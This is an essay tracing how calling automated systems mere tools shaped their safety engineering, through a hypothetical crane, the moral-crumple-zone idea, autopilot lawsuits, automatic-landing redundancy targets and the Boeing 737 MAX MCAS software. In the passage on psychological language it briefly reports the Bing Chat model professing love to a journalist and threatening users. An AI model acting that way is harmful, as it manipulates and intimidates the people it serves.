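# Calling automated systems mere tools, and how it affected their safety engineering

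## The claim and how a historical case can test it

Tool framing means describing an automated system as a passive instrument whose user is responsible for its behaviour. A manufacturer uses it when calling an autopilot "an aid to the pilot" or a diagnostic program "support for the clinician's judgement". Several critics of automation come close to claiming that tool framing has held back safety engineering, the work of finding how a system can cause harm and then designing, testing and monitoring it to keep the risk below a stated level. If the machine is only an instrument, the reasoning goes, safety is a matter of training, warning and disciplining its user, and the design can stay as it is.

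Automation is a matter of degree. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) draws on the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who define automation as any device or system that partly or fully does a job that a person did before or conceivably could do. They set out ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that makes every decision without human input. Most systems that matter for safety fall between those extremes, with a machine doing the work and a person beside it, so people can disagree about which of the two is in charge. Autopilots, industrial controllers, medical software and trading algorithms have been in use long enough for their records to show how that disagreement went. People are now having the same argument about AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software over many steps with little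 human direction, and about how much oversight (testing, monitoring, access limits and human review) they need.

The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, calling a machine a mere tool caused the delay, where "delay" means the time between a hazard becoming known and a binding requirement or standard design practice that deals with it. On this view, people with the same money and knowledge would have made the machine safe sooner if they had described it differently. In the weak form, the description only justified a delay that had other causes. For example, a maker who was never going to pay for a second sensor could use "it is just a tool" as a respectable reason for leaving it out. Better wording would speed up safety work if the strong form is true, but would only remove one excuse if the weak form is. The two forms can overlap, because an excuse that a regulator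 accepts can itself become a cause and prolong a delay for years after the original cause has gone.

Tool framing is also a kind of deflationary framing, which means describing a system as less capable, less new or less autonomous than others say it is. Someone can deflate a system ("this is ordinary software") without saying who is responsible for it.

### Four routes from a description to a safety decision

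A description can affect safety only by changing what someone does, and this could plausibly happen in four ways. A hypothetical crane in a steel yard illustrates them. The crane lifts and stacks plates by itself, making 400 lifts a day, while an operator watches from a cab and can press a stop button. About once in 20,000 lifts, dust on the height sensor causes a false reading and the crane swings a plate across a walkway at head height. The manufacturer's manual describes the crane as a tool and the operator as responsible for every lift.

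In the first route, the manufacturer's own engineers hand responsibility to the operator. They know about the dust, but the only safeguard they list is "operator stops the lift". This makes the operator a human backup, a person the designers count on to notice and correct a failure in place of protection built into the machine. The fault occurs once every 50 working days, so if the operator catches nine in ten, a plate crosses the walkway once every 500 working days, or about every two years. Once the manufacturer has sold a hundred cranes, this happens about once a week. The alternative is redundancy, meaning duplicate parts that let the system keep working, or fail safely, when one part fails. With a second sensor, and a rule that the crane stops when the two disagree, both would have to misread on the same lift. That would happen once in 400 million lifts if the faults were independent,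 though they would not be entirely so, because dust that settles on one sensor will tend to settle on its neighbour. An engineer who writes "operator stops the lift" can skip this calculation, which a safety target (a numerical limit on how often a dangerous failure may occur) would require.

Nine in ten is also a generous estimate. People check a system less and less when it is usually right, which researchers call automation complacency. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, judge human backups to automation "generally ineffective" for this reason. They cite work going back to 1983 on how people who are not actively in control lose track of what the system is doing. Even attentive operators sometimes lack the time and information to catch errors. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability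 in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes operators of the Patriot missile system who had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, on displays that were confusing and often wrong.

On the second route, lawmakers create a scope exemption, a legal rule that frees a system from safety requirements because a human is said to make the decision. Suppose the national rules on automatic lifting gear require independent testing only for machines that act "without human decision". The operator nominally approves each lift, so the crane falls outside the rules.

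The third route begins when a plate hits someone. The investigator finds that the stop button worked but the operator pressed it late, and records "human error". Elish points out that this phrase generally refers to the operator's error, not the designers'. After twenty such accidents at twenty yards, the file would list twenty slow operators and contain nothing about sensors. This also distorts measurements of delay. Delay is measured from when the hazard becomes known, so if every report names an operator, the measurement starts late and the delay looks short.

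The fourth route is the safety budget. The yard's safety manager spends it on the problems in the accident file, so it pays for refresher courses and a brighter button. An engineer who asks for a second sensor has no incident to cite.

Something like this happened in early factories. Kroll and colleagues recall that when mechanisation injured large numbers of workers, both factory owners and machine designers blamed misuse. The eventual remedy was a change in design. They quote a safety writer of 1915 who wanted safeguards that would keep a machine from running until the operator had performed any act essential to safety. For the crane, that would mean a hoist that will not lift until the walkway gate is shut.

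### Elish's moral crumple zone

The best-known account of misplaced blame in automated systems is Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control. The term compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame, to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. Elish developed the idea from earlier work with Tim Hwang on the legal history of autopilots.

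Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve opened and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission identified systemic problems and called for better control-room design, but its members also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without the human failures.

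In the second case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two junior pilots, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers, then had to fly by hand at high altitude. All 228 people on board died. Elish points out that an autopilot is certified as working correctly so long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over, and that certification doesn't cover the handover itself. So when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

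This is good evidence for the third route but weaker evidence for the others. Elish writes about perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and explicitly not about legal liability. She adds that the metaphors people use for a new technology influence how courts interpret it, which is relevant to the second route, but she cites legal scholars for this and does not demonstrate it. A bigger problem is that nobody had sold these machines as passive tools. Elish quotes a 1986 newspaper article in which an aviation expert promised that the new Airbus A320's computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot", yet pilots flying a later Airbus were still blamed. Blaming the operator therefore does not prove that anyone called the machine a tool. Operators are also not always blamed, and Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, where months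 of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer before newspapers reported the accidents.

### Neutral instruments and missing culprits

Tool framing rests on an older view that technology is neutral. On this view, an artefact has no purposes of its own, so praise and blame belong to whoever uses it. The popular version is the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* includes the slogan alongside the remark that blaming a computer, unlike blaming a gun, is "just plausible enough to tempt us".

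The classic objection comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) argued that people can judge machines for the forms of power and authority built into them as well as for their efficiency. The steel-yard crane is a small example. Its single sensor and its stop button determine, before anyone uses it, that the manufacturer saves the price of a part, the operator answers for the result and whoever is on the walkway bears the danger, and skilful use can't change that. Winner's argument counts against the neutrality of designs, but it leaves open whether designers would have built something else if they had used other words.

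Ordinary standards of blame do not favour the neutral view either. The current version of the encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions for responsibility that most philosophers share: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known the consequences, and was free to act otherwise. The manual assigns responsibility to the crane operator even though the operator has only a button and perhaps three seconds, has never heard about the dust, and did not choose the arrangement.

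In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked why so often nobody is held accountable when computers do harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) revisits her four barriers to accountability. So many people contribute to a program that no single one is clearly at fault ("many hands"). Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software ("bugs"). People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Software companies claim strong ownership rights while disclaiming liability in the licence. The 2022 paper adds a variation, "the human user as scapegoat", in which a manufacturer alleges misuse to cover for an unclear or misleading design. The paper's example is Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

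Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer with blaming the bullet in a shooting. She denied as firmly as any manufacturer that the machine is an agent, and concluded from this that the people who make and own computers should answer for them. Tool framing therefore combines two separate ideas, that the machine is not an agent and that its user is the one responsible. The first does not imply the second. If the head flies off a new hammer, most people would hold the manufacturer responsible, even though nobody thinks the hammer had intentions.

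Some writers think the danger now lies in psychological language rather than in calling systems tools. In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that words such as "learns", "complies" and "decides" shift responsibility onto an AI agent, which cannot bear it, and they present this as the mirror image of Elish's crumple zone. Their opening example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 professed love to a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft explained that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and capped their length. But the cap would also be a sensible engineering measure if the fault were described in purely technical terms, and Lasser-Chere and colleagues concede that they cannot show that different vocabulary would have led to different engineering decisions. Anyone who blames tool framing for a delay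 has the same difficulty showing that different words would have prevented it.

### Four questions for each case

*Don't blame me* (2026) varied one thing at a time in an experiment with 274 people overseeing a simulated drone. Historians can't do that with past events, but four questions help them tell whether a description affected a system's safety engineering or was merely in use at the time.

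The description should have been in use before the harm, because one that first appears afterwards may be only a defence. The newspaper headlines about Three Mile Island fail this test because they followed the accident. Elon Musk's statement of October 2015 passes. He said that drivers using Tesla's Autosteer had to keep their hands on the wheel and could not abdicate responsibility, and the first widely discussed death in a Tesla on Autopilot came the following year. Dating needs more care when there is a series of accidents, because an excuse first used after the first accident can still delay safety improvements before the fifth.

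*Does a document tie it to a safety decision?* Musk's statement does not, because it shows only how the head of a company described a product, not why its engineers left something out. Better evidence would be a hazard log entry closed with "operator stops the lift", a filing to a regulator, a clause in a statute, or the minutes of a meeting that rejected a second sensor. Statutes are public, but hazard logs usually come out only through a lawsuit or an official inquiry. The surviving evidence therefore leans towards scope exemptions and disasters, and there is little record of cases where people called a machine a tool and made it safe anyway.

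The nearest thing to an experiment is a case where the description of a technology changed but the technology did not, and the strong form of the claim depends on whether safety work changed in such cases. American cars come close. As Kroll and colleagues tell it, the industry blamed crashes on reckless drivers until Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) recast them as a problem that manufacturers shared. Congress passed a federal vehicle safety law in 1966, when the cars were much the same as before. But Nader also supplied evidence and publicity, so it is hard to say which of the three moved Congress. Self-driving cars show that the order can be reversed, with engineers learning something first and the driver's role changing as a result. Elish reports that Google's developers stopped relying on a human driver to take over in emergencies because they had decided that they could not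 reasonably solve the handover problem.

*What else explains the delay?* The obvious alternatives are cost, ignorance and lobbying, and Kroll and colleagues would add rushed schedules and managers who do not want bad news. Each leaves different evidence. If cost was the obstacle, manufacturers should have adopted the remedy once it became cheap, whatever they called the machine. If ignorance was the obstacle, nobody should have proposed the remedy earlier. Lobbying is harder to separate from the tool label, because lobbyists can argue that "the user is in charge". But they also have arguments that don't depend on the label. Cooper and colleagues note that the software industry persuaded Congress that legal constraints would stifle innovation, which works just as well for a machine that nobody calls a tool. If that argument alone would have been enough to cause the delay, only the weak form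 of the claim can still hold.

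## Aircraft autopilots and automatic landing

An autopilot keeps an aircraft at a chosen attitude, height or course without continuous input from the pilot. The American inventor Lawrence Sperry got one to work in flight in 1913. It used a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps its orientation while the aircraft tilts around it. The autopilot measured the angle between the gyroscope and the aircraft, and when the aircraft tilted, an electric servomotor pulled the cables to the control surfaces until it was level again. The device controlled two of the aircraft's three axes of rotation, so it could steady the aircraft but not steer it to a destination.

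Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilots and legal liability, found that the press of the 1940s described autopilots less as tools for pilots than as replacements for them, although "tool" seems a natural word for a machine that held the aircraft steady while the pilot decided everything else.

### Replacements in the press, instruments in law

As early as 1916, a *New York Times* headline promised that a device like Sperry's would make airships "foolproof". Thirty years later a Chicago reporter wrote that a new autopilot had almost removed the human element, because the pilot only had to monitor the equipment from takeoff until the aeroplane stopped on the runway. In 1947 a US military transport flew from Newfoundland to England using instructions stored on punched cards. *Time* magazine reported that the electronics were called "the Brain",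 and that most of the crew had so little to do that they played cards and read books.

Airlines, meanwhile, dressed their crews in military-style uniforms and advertised the pilot's skill and responsibility to passengers. People therefore heard both that the machine flew the aircraft and that a captain was in charge, but only the captain's responsibility became law. Under US federal regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. According to Elish and Hwang, courts have consistently upheld this rule. The pilot, and in most cases the airline, is held responsible whether the pilot used the autopilot, left it off, misused it or acted on false information from it. A manufacturer is liable only when someone can prove negligence or a defect.

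Tool framing makes the user responsible and describes the machine as passive. The pilot-in-command rule does only the first. It doesn't mention autopilots, and it applies equally to a pilot who misjudges the weather or the fuel, so writing it didn't require a view about automation.

US certification rules for smaller aeroplanes require that pilots can either disengage the autopilot quickly or overpower it by hand. Under guidance that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2011, the aeroplane must remain safe in climb, cruise and descent if the pilot waits three seconds between recognising a malfunction and starting to correct it. In manoeuvring and on the approach to landing, the allowance is one second. Neither period includes the time the pilot takes to recognise the malfunction. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure, and two aviation-law specialists,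 James Cooling and Paul Herbers, had reached the same conclusion in 1983. The Boeing 737 MAX case also involved assumptions about how fast pilots react.

These rules did, however, affect the design. If the pilot is to have three seconds, the manufacturer has to make sure that a faulty autopilot can do nothing irreversible in that time. *Category II Landing Approach System for Turbojet Aircraft* (Saul and Wilson, 1963) describes how Douglas dealt with a similar problem on its DC-9 airliner. A monitor watched the autopilot for active faults and disconnected it before the control surfaces had moved significantly. A fault in the monitor itself also disconnected the autopilot. Relying on the pilot thus led engineers to make the autopilot easy to remove from control. This approach works as long as a pilot is there and has enough time to take over.

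### What the courts decided

Elish and Hwang draw on several lawsuits, and two of the best known are weaker evidence than their summary suggests.

On 13 March 1961, an American Airlines flight from Los Angeles was approaching 27,000 feet when the crew engaged the autopilot control that holds altitude. The autopilot overcompensated and the nose dropped. The copilot disengaged it at once, but the movement had already thrown a passenger, Marion Nelson, about the cabin. There had been problems with the control the day before, for unknown reasons, and mechanics had replaced one component as a precaution. A trial judge found that the airline had not been careless. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Nelson v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1968) because the airline had produced no evidence that its ground crew had done the maintenance properly.

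The Nelson case was tried without a jury, and the California Court of Appeal declined to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, because Nelson's lawyers had not raised it at the trial. Elish and Hwang mistakenly describe a jury verdict and class the case as one of strict liability. The judges accepted that the crew had handled the aircraft properly and did not blame them, which counts against the idea that courts automatically blame the operator. The case also exposes a weakness in the certification rules, since the copilot did what those rules rely on pilots to do and passengers were still hurt. But the Nelsons had sued the airline, so the judges had no reason to ask whether the manufacturer should have built an autopilot that a single fault could not send into a dive.

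The second lawsuit followed the crash of an Allegheny Airlines flight into a mountain near Williamsport, Pennsylvania, in December 1959, which killed all but one of the passengers. The federal district court's opinion in *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corporation* (D. Md. 1962) shows that the suit was about a compass, although Elish and Hwang present it as an action against the maker of an autopilot. Relatives of the pilot and three other crew members argued that someone had accidentally pressed a button while the aircraft was banking, which briefly reset the compass to a false reading. They said Bendix, which had designed the button, should have put a guard around it.

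Judge Northrop ruled for Bendix without a trial. An unknown third party had built the switch in the aircraft, and Bendix's manual warned that someone might press the button by accident. In his view, the negligence of whoever built the switch and whoever pressed it superseded any negligence by Bendix. He found it no more unreasonable to leave the button unguarded than to leave a car's door handle unguarded. He also held that the design did include a guard of a sort, because a small lamp lit up for five to fifteen seconds after anyone pressed the button. This is a clear case of tool framing, since he accepted a warning and a lamp in place of a physical barrier. However, the device really was an instrument, so the case is little evidence of how judges treated machines that do the flying. The relatives also had no proof that anyone had pressed the button.

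Other cases in Elish and Hwang's history point in different directions. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small aeroplane crashed in the turbulent wake of a large jet. The court held the pilot responsible for failing to switch on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. This reasoning suggests that the court thought highly of the autopilot. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because there was enough evidence that the autopilot had been engaged and had malfunctioned. Such evidence rarely survives a crash. Cooling and Herbers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs hardly ever win against autopilot manufacturers, and the difficulty of proof may explain much of this, regardless of how people describe autopilots.

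### Landing where the pilot cannot see

A pilot who takes over from a failed autopilot in cruise usually has enough height to recover, but a pilot landing in fog has no such margin. The radio guidance that airports adopted after the Second World War was accurate enough to bring an aircraft down to about 200 feet, where the pilot had to see the runway or abandon the landing. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 12 feet per second, so it covers the last 100 feet in about eight seconds. If the autopilot fails during those seconds, the pilot must notice the fault, work out where the aircraft is and land it by hand without being able to see the runway.

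Fog gave Britain a particular reason to work on automatic landing. During the war, bombers had returned in the early morning to find all their airfields covered in it, and crews had died. The government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945 and 1946, with staff from its aircraft and radar research establishments. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, explained that the unit put automatic landing ahead of further improvements to the approach because the new radio guidance would already make landing in bad weather considerably easier over the next few years. The engineers laid magnetic cables along both sides of a runway to keep the aircraft aligned with it, and developed a radio altimeter accurate to two feet to measure height. They demonstrated a complete automatic landing in July 1950, and by October 1958 they had made more than 2,000, with a precision that human pilots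 could not match even in good visibility.

All these landings used a single channel, one chain of sensors, computer and motors with nothing to take over if it failed. That was acceptable for test pilots who could choose their weather, but not for airliners carrying passengers in thick fog. In 1957 the British manufacturer Smiths studied what it called a multiplex autopilot, with two or three channels working side by side. In late 1958 British European Airways decided that its new jet, the Trident, should eventually be able to operate in all weathers, and asked Smiths for a suitable system. Smiths gave the Trident three channels. Another British company, Elliott, gave the Vickers VC10 two self-checking autopilots and an automatic switch from one to the other.

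American officials had preferred to keep the pilot in control and provide better instruments. In 1961 the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to England to have the British system installed, and the results did much to persuade the agency to support automatic landing. But in September 1963, according to Saul and Wilson, it was still planning to find out how well pilots could land on instruments alone.

Saul and Wilson, engineers at Douglas, relied on human backup in their plans for the DC-9. They wanted the aircraft to be able to approach in cloud as low as 100 feet. They counted the pilot, the copilot and the autopilot as three separate ways of controlling the aircraft and called this "triple redundancy", which removed the need for a second autopilot. They admitted that this depended on the pilots recognising a failure promptly. Their stated reason was that using the pilot as much as possible to monitor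 the system helped to reduce the cost of equipment.

Douglas left out a redundant part because a human was there to do its job, and said so in writing before any accident, but its motive was money. The arrangement was reasonable for what Douglas wanted, since a DC-9 pilot at 100 feet would either see the runway and land by hand or climb away. The British engineers wanted to continue below that height without seeing anything, and a pilot serving as the third channel was of little use for that.

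### One accident in ten million landings

Once engineers could no longer count on the pilot, they had to decide how reliable the machine should be. *Aircraft System Safety*, Bond's (2006) doctoral thesis on how the industry assesses risk, traces this standard to the late 1950s, when the British companies working on automatic landing asked their regulator, the Air Registration Board, for reliability requirements. The Board had years of statistics on the causes of landing accidents, which showed a rate of about one accident in a million from all causes and about one in ten million for accidents to which a system failure had contributed. It took the second figure as the limit for new systems, so that automatic landing would be no more likely to kill people than existing equipment failures were.

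The manufacturers helped to shape the requirement. Howard, who worked on autopilots at Elliott, refers in *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (1992) to a paper on reliability requirements for automatic landing that he and a colleague, G. S. Bishop, submitted to one of the Board's committees in March 1960. The Board issued its own requirements as Paper 367, which Tait (1994), in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*, dates to November 1961. That was before any airline had landed passengers automatically in fog, so the delay that critics of tool framing complain about did not occur here.

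Accounts differ on whether the Board's figure was per flying hour or per landing. Bond gives the accident rate per flying hour. At the 1963 symposium where Saul and Wilson presented their plans, Webber and Page, of the British Aircraft Corporation, described a target of one fatal accident in ten million uses of the landing system. They said that the Board's figure applied to "the critical phase of the approach, flareout and landing". In the flareout, the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown to slow its descent. The original target must have been per landing, because these engineers were designing to the requirement at the time, and an automatic landing system does its work once per flight, however long the flight lasts. Bond also describes the data as statistics on landing accidents, which fits a rate per landing better than one per flying hour. On a three-hour flight, a limit of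 one accident in ten million flying hours would allow three times as many accidents per landing as the Board did.

Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, extended the method from landing to the whole aircraft. Bond reports that its designers expected about 100 different system failures that could each destroy it. If the total risk was to stay at one in ten million, each of them could have a hundredth of it:

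1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

This is the origin of the one-in-a-billion limit that aviation regulators still apply to any single catastrophic failure. The limit on each failure is a hundred times stricter, but the limit on all of them together is unchanged, because a hundred failures at one in a billion each add up to the same one in ten million as before. Bond's description of this as a hundredfold improvement in safety therefore doesn't follow. The flying hour is a sensible unit for an aircraft as a whole, and later certification practice uses it.

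Nobody could check such figures by experiment. To be 95 per cent confident that a system causes no more than one accident in ten million landings, a manufacturer would need about 30 million landings without an accident. By 1980, the Trident fleet had made just over 50,000 automatic landings in service. Webber and Page accepted that only a rigorous analysis of possible faults could show that a system met the target, and they proposed to start in better weather and lower the weather limits as experience grew. Bond describes a danger of relying on such analysis, which Concorde engineers called becoming "probability happy". They warned each other against adjusting the numbers until they met the target and forgetting to ask whether the system made sense.

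### Why the engineers wanted three channels

Suppose, for illustration, that an automatic landing system with a single channel fails once in 10,000 landings, and that every failure the pilot does not correct causes a fatal accident. The accident rate is then the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the pilot misses. To meet the target of one fatal accident in ten million landings, the pilot could miss no more than one failure in 1,000. The pilot would have to achieve this in fog, within seconds, after thousands of landings without a failure.

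A second channel helps less than one might expect. If the two disagree, the system knows that something is wrong but not which of them to believe, so the safe response is to disconnect both and hand control back to the pilot. Engineers called this "fail soft". It protects the aircraft from a violent manoeuvre, but with two channels that can each fail, it also doubles the number of times when the automatic landing stops. A third channel allows a majority vote. When one disagrees with the other two, the system ignores it and carries on, so the landing is lost only if at least two fail on the same landing. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that a given pair fails together is one in 10,000 times one in 10,000. This gives:

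3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million

That is about a third of what the target allows, and the pilot hasn't had to do anything.

| Arrangement | After one fault | How often the automatic landing fails |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | The system fails | 1 in 10,000 landings |
| Two channels that check each other | Both disconnect | 2 in 10,000 landings |
| Three independent channels with a majority vote | The other two carry on | 3 in 100 million landings |
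| Three channels, with 1 fault in 100 shared by all | The other two carry on unless the fault is shared | About 1 in a million landings |

The last row of the table shows why independence matters so much. If one in every 100 faults affects all three channels, shared faults alone will make the system fail once in a million landings, which is ten times the target. In this example, no more than about one fault in 1,400 may be shared. The reliability of the individual parts matters far less. A manufacturer that connected three excellent channels to one power supply could lose nearly all the benefit of having three.

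Howard's 1963 paper on the VC10 is largely about this problem. His team gave each autopilot and the unit that checked it separate power supplies and electrical connectors, and put an insulating barrier between their wiring bundles wherever they had to share a duct. They took airspeed readings from separate tubes on the outside of the aircraft, so that ice, an insect or a bird could not block both at once. They also looked for dormant faults, which have no effect until a second fault occurs. One small switch in the pilot's controls could stick without anyone noticing, so they designed the mechanism so that a stuck switch would disable the pilot's pitch wheels the next time the crew engaged the autopilot, and the crew would then report the fault.

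Separating sensors does not always protect them from a shared hazard. When Air France Flight 447 flew into ice crystals, the crystals reached all its airspeed tubes at the same time.

### Whether landing was simply the more dangerous part

Engineers may have put more effort into automatic landing only because landing is more dangerous than cruising, regardless of whether a pilot could take over. That danger must explain part of the extra effort. The Board based its target on landing accidents, and nobody would pay for three channels to hold an aircraft level at 27,000 feet if a failure there usually meant only that the pilot had to take the controls.

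Engineers added redundancy for the tasks that a person could not take over in time. The Smiths system had three channels for pitch and roll, but its automatic throttle did not have to survive a failure, because the pilot could move the throttles by hand. Webber and Page planned something similar for the BAC One-Eleven, a short-haul jet. The system would keep working after a fault in pitch, but would only fail softly in steering left and right, because the pilot would by then be lining up with the runway by eye. These differences arose within a single landing, on the same aircraft and in the same weather, so danger alone does not explain them.

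The comparison isn't perfect, because a pitch fault close to the ground is also more likely to be fatal than a throttle fault, and severe faults tend to leave less time to respond. Still, the engineers gave the pilot's ability to take over as their reason, and they could not judge that ability from the danger of landing alone.

Cost explains the years of single-channel autopilots better than ignorance does, since Tait traces the use of duplicate parts for safety, under other names, back to Victorian engineering. Webber and Page estimated that equipment for landing in all weathers would make up three or four per cent of the price of a long-range jet, but as much as nine or ten per cent for a short-haul one. BOAC, the British long-haul airline, asked for automatic landing on the VC10 early in its design. The One-Eleven had no such customer, so its manufacturer offered a range of systems, from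 a basic autopilot to fully automatic landing, and let each airline choose. BOAC's successor stopped using automatic landing on most VC10 flights in 1974 to save money. Redundant autopilots came into use when an airline stood to gain from flying in fog and a regulator required redundancy for it.

This evidence counts against the strong form of the claim, that tool framing itself causes the delay. The pilot in command is still legally responsible for an aircraft that lands itself, so the legal description stayed the same while the engineering changed completely. Where the description did change, it changed after the design work. Howard thought a new description depended on a change in design, writing in 1963 that once autopilot designers made wider use of his methods of detecting faults, it might be possible to give these systems "part responsibility for aircraft overall safety".

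### The pilot as a source of error

The targets covered equipment but not the effect on people of working for years with machines that rarely fail. In 1980 the human-factors researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry addressed this problem in *Flight-deck automation: promises and problems*. Cockpit design had for decades rested on the belief that more automation would mean fewer human mistakes. Wiener and Curry objected, writing in a sentence quoted by Elish and Hwang that "the assumption that automation can eliminate human error must be questioned". Citing later research, Elish and Hwang add that automation creates new and unexpected errors, and that skills fade when people seldom use them.

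Accident statistics from the period are consistent with this but do not prove it. The US National Transportation Safety Board named crew error as the cause of most American airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, while cockpits became steadily more automated. But overall safety improved over the same years, and as equipment gets more reliable, a larger share of the remaining accidents will involve people, even if the people perform no worse than before. Investigators may also have stopped looking for causes too soon once they found crew error, as Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone would suggest. The Safety Board acknowledged in a 1994 study that accidents in which investigators cite the crew typically involve other human, mechanical and environmental factors too.

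Certification rules give designers some responsibility for mistakes in the cockpit. Bond reproduces a clause from the rules for large aeroplanes that requires manufacturers to design systems, controls and warnings to "minimise crew errors which would create additional hazards". It is unclear whether Wiener and Curry influenced it. The clause treats error as something design can make more or less likely, contrary to the judge's view of the unguarded compass button. But "minimise" is a much looser requirement than one in a billion, and a manufacturer can argue about whether it has done enough.

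Howard, who had helped bring numerical targets into aviation, came to think they covered too little. By 1992 the fatal accident rate of large jets had barely changed for more than 15 years. He proposed setting targets for air transport as a whole, so that a single assessment would cover the aircraft, air traffic control, navigation and how airlines manage their flights.

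## The Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software

Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit applies only to failures that a manufacturer classes as catastrophic. If engineers decide that pilots could cope with a failure, they can put it in a milder class and use simpler equipment. Boeing did this with the flight-control software of the 737 MAX, which began carrying passengers in May 2017. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two planes. In both, one faulty sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

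*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, made public many of Boeing's records of how it chose to describe the flight-control software. Such records rarely become public. The staff wrote the report after receiving about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

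### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737's old engines were only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

The change affected how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust at a high angle of attack tended to raise the nose further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt the resistance decrease, although the rules call for a smooth increase. Boeing considered fixing this with small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not work well enough, and it then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics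 Augmentation System, or MCAS.

A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. If the reading was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It did this without any command from the pilot.

The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If the sensor in use was stuck on a high reading, MCAS would push the nose down, and the pilots would use their trim switches to bring the stabiliser back. The reading would still be high, so MCAS would push the nose down again. Pulling on the column moves only the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, and a stabiliser tilted far enough can overpower them. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations with no correction,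 the column became too heavy to move. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Pilots could stop it by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches, if they recognised the problem in time.

Early versions of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

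Boeing already knew how to build a safer MCAS. The version on its KC-46 refuelling tanker for the US Air Force used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. The tanker's pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick. The MAX already carried a second sensor, so the price of adding one can't explain the design of its MCAS.

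### "An addition to Speed Trim"

Earlier 737s had the Speed Trim System, which also moved the stabiliser automatically. On 21 May 2013 Boeing employees recorded a problem in the company's compliance database, writing that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" because it meant changing manuals and training. They suggested dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as a revised form of Speed Trim.

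In an email of 7 June, Boeing staff recorded their agreement to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. According to the email, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function. Staff also arranged for a presentation to European regulators to use the same description. The plan was approved by an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf.

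The description was technically correct, as the House committee concedes, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system. But no earlier commercial aircraft had used MCAS, and it moved the stabiliser faster than Speed Trim did. The Indonesian investigators thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for Speed Trim's.

Boeing's staff chose the wording five years before the first crash, and they wrote down the safety work that they hoped to avoid. Many accounts of tool framing lack such evidence of timing and intent. The wording affected some later decisions more than others.

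### How Boeing classified the hazard

The wording probably had little effect on the original safety classification, because engineers were already discussing the classification in November 2012, six months earlier. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved without their command. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who reported this asked whether pilots with training and knowledge of MCAS would respond quickly enough for the failure to be classed as "hazardous", or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and class it as catastrophic.

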